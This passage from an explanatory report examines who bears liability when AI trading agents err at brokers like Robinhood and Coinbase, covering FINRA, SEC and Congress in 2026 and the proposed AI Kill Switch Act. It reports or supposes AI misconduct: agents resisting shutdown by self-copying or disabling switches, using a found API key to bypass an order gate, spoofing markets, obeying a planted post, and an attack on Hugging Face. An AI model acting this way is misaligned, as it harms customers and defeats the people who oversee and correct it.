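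Coinbase has a second product, Coinbase Advisor, which is registered with the SEC as an investment adviser. This makes it a *fiduciary*, with a legal duty to act in the client's interest. It also needs the customer's approval before every action. Even there, the terms make customers fully responsible for their own trading.

Robinhood treats an agent's investment decisions as the customer's own. In LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026), Husch Blackwell lawyers quote a term under which customers "assume all risk for trades executed by AI agents". They think the wording suggests that customers would also be responsible for any laws the agent breaks. According to Finder, Robinhood's support staff can compare the customer's instruction with what the agent did. That would help show whether the agent misread the instruction, but under these terms the customer bears the loss either way.

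There is a fair argument for such terms. The customer chooses the agent, writes the instruction and decides how much to deposit, while the broker cannot see why the agent places an order. If brokers had to refund every bad trade, customers could take reckless risks and keep only the gains. But the argument is much weaker when the broker supplies the agent, or when a simple check by the broker would have caught the order.

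A contract also cannot cancel a broker's duties to its regulators. Section 29(a) of the Securities Exchange Act voids any term that waives compliance with the Act or the SEC's rules. A broker that skipped its checks under Rule 15c3-5 could still be fined, whatever its customers had agreed to, though the fine would not necessarily compensate them.

### US regulators and Congress in 2026

Regulators generally hold that existing rules already cover AI. FINRA's *GenAI*, part of its 2026 report, states that FINRA's rules are technologically neutral, including the requirement that each firm supervise its business. It adds that firms developing agents may want to consider where a person should review an agent's actions and how to track and restrict those actions. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert, a FINRA executive, lists trade-execution agents among the types that firms are beginning to explore.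 The post, which InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* dates to January 27, creates no new requirements.

FINRA's suggestions are sensible, but they are written for brokers that use agents in their own business. When a customer connects Claude to a brokerage account, the broker has neither built nor chosen the agent.

SEC chairman Paul Atkins left the same question open in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*. He rejected the idea that AI needs entirely new regulations and said that firms "remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy". Robinhood clearly deploys the agent inside its own app, but it could argue that customers deploy outside agents and that it provides only the connection.

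Members of Congress pressed for answers in June. Senator Mark Warner (2026) wrote to the Treasury on June 2 that unclear rules for AI agents in finance were holding back innovation and putting customers at risk. On June 23, Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other House Democrats sent the SEC 13 questions about agents on retail brokerage platforms. They asked:

- whether a customer's use of an outside agent reduces the broker's duties, such as supervision and getting a good price for orders;
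- when an agent's developer would have to register as a broker or investment adviser;
- whether the SEC had required or recommended limits on funding, positions or order sizes, or procedures for trade approval and customer disputes;
- whether it had studied herding, prompt injection and trading on false information;
- whether it needed new powers from Congress.

They also urged the SEC to return to the issues in its 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in brokers' predictive software, which it withdrew in 2025, and wanted a reply by July 31. The blog elmerdata.ai, in *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (2026), had found no public answer by August 13, and Finder knew of none either. Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee also collected comments on AI in finance more widely, including *Response to the House Financial Services Committee Democrats' Request for Information*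 (2026) from Better Markets, an advocacy group for financial regulation.

Intent is one of the hardest legal problems. US law bans *spoofing* in futures markets. Spoofing is placing an order with the intent to cancel it before it trades, usually to mislead others about demand. Suppose a customer asks an agent to buy at the best possible price, and the agent discovers that it can lower the price by placing and withdrawing large sell orders. The customer never intended this, and a court may not accept that software can intend anything. According to LexBlog, the futures regulator's 2024 advisory on AI does not explain how the ban would apply. A broker can watch for this pattern of orders and stop it without determining whether anyone intended it.

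### A developer's duty to stop a model

On July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its models' attack on Hugging Face, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced H.R. 9917 in the House. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would put a duty on companies that offer large models to others through an API or hosted service. The sponsor's text, *AI Kill Switch Act* (Lieu, 2026), defines these as models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop and earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year.

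Such a company would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access and shut the model down. It would also have to be able to suspend one account, one user or a "use pattern" that threatens serious harm or breaks the law. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after an incident, in consultation with the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court.

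Most trading losses would be far too small to count as an incident. One definition covers unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in economic damage. In October, $100 million was about 40% of all the money in Robinhood's agent accounts. But the definition also includes any "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, whatever the size of the loss. An agent that found another API key and used it to get around its order gate might qualify, even if it bought only $100 of shares.

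The House bill was in committee in late August, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act*. Rep. Ted Lieu called for Congress to pass it before the end of the year in his office's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). A Senate bill announced in September would require an "emergency button" for shutting down AI systems, according to IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated*. That article, written after Nvidia launched a monitoring product on September 28, still described both bills as proposals.

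Even if Congress enacted these duties, they could not replace a broker's. Stopping a model does not cancel the orders it already has waiting at the exchange, and a broker that blocks the model's orders cannot prevent it from trading through another broker. A broker's software can also reject an order in milliseconds, while the bill's emergency power requires three senior officials to confer after an incident.

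Shutting a model down could also harm customers whose agents were working properly. If a shutdown order cut off a popular model, every hedge it managed would go unattended at once. The bill would have the Secretary consider less drastic measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability or switching to an earlier version. For trading, suspending a use pattern looks more suitable, because the AI company could block calls to brokers' order tools and leave the model available for everything else.

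Critics of the bill doubt that a kill switch would work. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* warns that models may resist by copying themselves, hiding their motives or disabling the switch. Jason Rebholz, co-founder of the security company Evoke Security, told IT Brew that a universal switch was "near impossible to implement today" and compared it to shutting down the internet. He is probably right about a switch for all AI, but the bill requires less, and a company that runs a model on its own servers can usually refuse requests. The bill does nothing about models that customers have downloaded and run at home, where no company can end access.

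Another objection concerns who decides. IT Brew asks whether the supplier or the business's own technology chief should press the button when a business builds AI into its software. The bill gives the final word in an emergency to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who can weigh a national threat but knows nothing about individual portfolios. Rule 15c3-5 works better for trading because the broker, who can see the account, has sole control of the limits. Rebholz also recommends local control, with each organisation restricting its own agents and keeping outside agents out of its systems.

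### Four parties and one bad order

Suppose a customer rents a trading agent from a small software company, which built it on a large AI company's model. The agent reads a planted post and spends the customer's entire $10,000 on a little-known stock at the current market price. The stock soon loses most of its value. Each of the four parties could have prevented or reduced the loss, but none was clearly required to.

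| Party | What it could have done | Its legal position in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trained the model to distrust unsourced posts, or blocked the account | No settled duty for trades; the House bill would require the ability to stop the model |
| Agent builder | Required approval for large orders, or checked a second source | Unclear whether it must register as an adviser or broker |
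| Broker | Rejected an order for the whole account | Must check credit and obvious errors, but need not limit a cash customer's loss |
| Customer | Deposited less, or set a limit where the broker offers one | Bears the loss under the platform's terms |

The agent builder is the least visible of the four. Rule 15c3-5 does not apply to it, and it is far too small to fall under the kill-switch bill. If its agent counts as giving investment advice, the builder may have to register with the SEC and act in its customers' interest. LexBlog's lawyers expect the SEC to decide such questions case by case, with court battles that could last years. A builder with few assets might also be unable to pay if it lost.

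Congress or the SEC could reduce the gap most easily at the broker, which already checks orders and knows which accounts belong to agents. A rule could require every agent account to start with a low order limit and a loss stop, which customers could raise with their own login. Coinbase already has the software for this, so the cost should be modest, though customers with larger strategies would need an extra step before trading.
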